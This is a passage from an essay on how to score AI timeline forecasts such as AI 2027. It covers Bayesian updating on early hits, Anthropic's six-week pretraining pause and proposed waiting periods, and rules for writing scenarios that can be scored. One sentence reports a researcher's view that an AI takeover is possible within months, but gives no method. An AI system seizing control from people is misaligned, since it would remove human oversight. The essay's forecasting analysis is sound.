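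The November forecast was a much bigger change for Lifland. In August he gave an Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. Three months later he thought a SAR, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of such revisions but thought many of them should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace.

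Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but these authors have published so many dates that at least one date will probably look good afterwards. A scorer should therefore mark every version, or choose one before the outcome is known. Readers should also expect further large revisions, because Lifland's forecast moved by at least two years in three months.

### How much should the early hits count?

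Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Suppose also that early hits as good as those of *AI 2027* had a probability of 0.8 if a fast takeoff was coming and 0.6 if a slow one was. After seeing the hits, this person should believe in a fast takeoff with probability:

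(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The hits add only six percentage points because they were nearly as likely under the slow view. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily for decades could also have expected better coding agents, bigger data centres and higher revenue by 2026.

People who think the record should count for more can dispute the figure of 0.6. Todd found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than there was. If the slow view gave the early hits a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the same calculation gives 63%. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also foresaw several earlier transitions, so it seems reasonable to trust its author more on the next one.

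This is a good argument against anyone who expected AI to stall before 2026, but a weaker one against people who expected rapid progress and doubt that it will turn into an explosion. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines soon were no more accurate about 2025 than other respondents, so the smaller increase is probably closer to the truth.

METR's finding is stronger evidence because it concerns the acceleration itself. Suppose the person who is now at 36% thinks such a finding had a 30% chance of appearing by November under a fast takeoff and a 5% chance under a slow one. Their probability of a fast takeoff should rise to about 77%. But a quirk of the benchmark, or of the models METR compared, might have produced the same finding under a slow takeoff. If allowing for that raises the 5% to 15%, their probability should rise only to about 53%. How far to update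 depends mostly on how reliable the finding is, which outsiders cannot judge well.

The finding is also stronger evidence about SARs than about TED-AI. Tadepalli, whose earlier explainer largely confirmed METR's results, points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern the automation of AI research, whereas sceptics mostly doubt the next step. They think a superhuman AI researcher could still lack the data it needs to master other kinds of work. METR's finding is about equally likely whether or not they are right, so it should hardly change their minds on that point.

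Mowshowitz expects the next step to be quick, because a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. But so far, AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, which supports Tadepalli's doubt about the rest of white-collar work.

### The assumption that nobody slows down

Twenty days after the forecast came out, Anthropic announced a small slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry needs to slow down enough to proceed safely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage that describes the delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time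 to better protect the model's weights and to make its behaviour match its developers' intentions more reliably. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because they do not know the original schedule.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Research continues during the postponement. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without greatly changing when the technology arrives.

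Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimated that following this rule throughout a takeoff would delay a SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.

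Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because each new AI system starts helping to develop the next one later. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's results come from the same model, so these are not an independent check on them.

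Anthropic's measures are therefore too small to invalidate the forecast's premise, but they do show that a leading company will accept some delay before it has superhuman AI. In *AI 2027*, the decision whether to slow down comes only after the leading company has superhuman AI.

In the forecasts about Ukraine, evidence of Russia's preparations was a better guide than arguments about what would serve Putin's interests, which suggests a way to judge the chance of a larger AI slowdown. Judging by interests, no company will stop while its rivals are a few months behind. But preparations for a slowdown include a delayed training run, a waiting period and a proposal to let the government block dangerous training. These don't make a large slowdown likely, and Amodei rejects a full pause, but it would be a mistake to treat the chance as zero.

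The chance of a slowdown can determine whether a SAR is more likely than not in 2027. If someone puts the chance of a SAR that year at 60% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown big enough to push it into 2028 at 25%, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

### Marking the forecast if a slowdown happens

If a large deliberate slowdown takes place before a SAR arrives, the November forecast should count as untested. Its authors did not predict that development would continue at full speed, and they have called for a pause. *AI 2027* is different because it describes what companies and governments do. If they slow down sharply before superhuman AI arrives, the scenario will have been wrong about that choice and should lose a single point.

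Someone has to define "substantial" before 2027 is over. A slowdown could count as substantial if, when it begins, it is estimated to delay a SAR by at least three months. Chip shortages, failed training runs and wars would not qualify, because they are not deliberate attempts to slow AI down.

Smaller slowdowns could extend the deadline. Lifland's estimates for the postponement and the 14-day wait add up to about 17 days, which would move the deadline from 31 December 2027 to 17 January 2028. A scorer should still report the result for the original date, because the extension comes from the forecasters' own model.

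Even with these rules, setting aside every future with a slowdown would bias the record, because companies and governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing fast. For example, suppose a SAR would arrive in 2027 in 60 of 100 possible futures if nobody intervened. If governments intervene in 20 of those 60 and in none of the others, 80 futures remain without a slowdown, and a SAR arrives in 40 of them. A forecaster who correctly gave a 60% chance of a SAR without intervention would seem overconfident, because the rate in the remaining futures is 50%.

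Anyone scoring TED-AI should use each author's own probability instead of the published range, because the middle of the range is 50%, which gets the same Brier score whatever happens.

The definition of a SAR is also hard to apply because it depends on what a company would prefer in a hypothetical situation, and no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test it. A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is easier to use, but it still left room for disagreement. It requires overall progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it.

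### Other forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Several other forecasters have made plain predictions for these years instead of writing stories. Tadepalli thinks superintelligence, by which he means roughly TED-AI, is unlikely to arrive in 2027. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

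| Source | First claim that can be marked | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI automates coding | March 2027 |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence does not arrive | End of 2027 |
| Redwood Research | AI cannot do month-long tasks with 80% reliability | Start of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Something close to a SAR exists, if nobody slows down | End of 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence exists | 2030 |

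Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project could both be right if a SAR arrives in 2027 and TED-AI doesn't. If neither arrives, Tadepalli will have done better, but forecasters who gave TED-AI a 35% chance will not have made a large error.

Redwood Research's claim predates the faster progress of 2026 and may fail early. A month of work is about 170 hours. Starting from the estimate of 27 hours in September 2026 and doubling every four months, AI would reach 170 hours in July 2027. If the horizon is only six hours at the end of 2026, as Todd expected, AI would reach 170 hours in about August 2028 at the same rate, and the claim would be true. A scorer has to choose now which measurement to use to judge the claim.

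The other claims also need more precise wording. "By 2030" could mean the first or the last day of that year, and people will disagree about what counts as close to a SAR.

Some statements cannot be scored because they give no probability. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to 12 months. If none happens by November 2027, that will not show he was wrong. General Milley's warning that Kyiv "could" fall has the same problem.

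### How to write a scenario that can be scored

Each of these rules would have prevented a problem in one of the scenarios or forecasts above.

- Give the main event a probability, and say whether its date is the mode or the median. Newspapers confused the two when they reported on *AI 2027*.
- State the premises at publication and say what would break them. The AI Futures Project clarified only in August 2026, 16 months after *AI 2027*, that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.
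- Use numbers where possible. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 claims about chip factories were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were.
- Choose evidence that the public will be able to see. METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic.
- Publish the data behind each graph. A wrong curve left *AI 2027* with two scores for the same prediction.
- Record which claims depend on which others. Without such a list, a scorer could count the failure of Googlezon in *EPIC 2014* several times.
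- Estimate what a predicted product would cost and earn. Kokotajlo did not do this for his game-playing AI companions.
- Ask people who disagree to give probabilities for the same claims on the same day. *The Year 2000* has no such baseline.
- Include some early claims on which those people differ, like the best questions in Scoblic and Tetlock's clusters. Even readers who expected slow progress agreed with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay up to 2026.
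- Keep the measures chosen at the start. The team behind *AI 2027* began to doubt its survey of public concern only after seeing the result.
- Leave out any date you would not defend later. Cheng later disowned the date in the title of his book about Taiwan.
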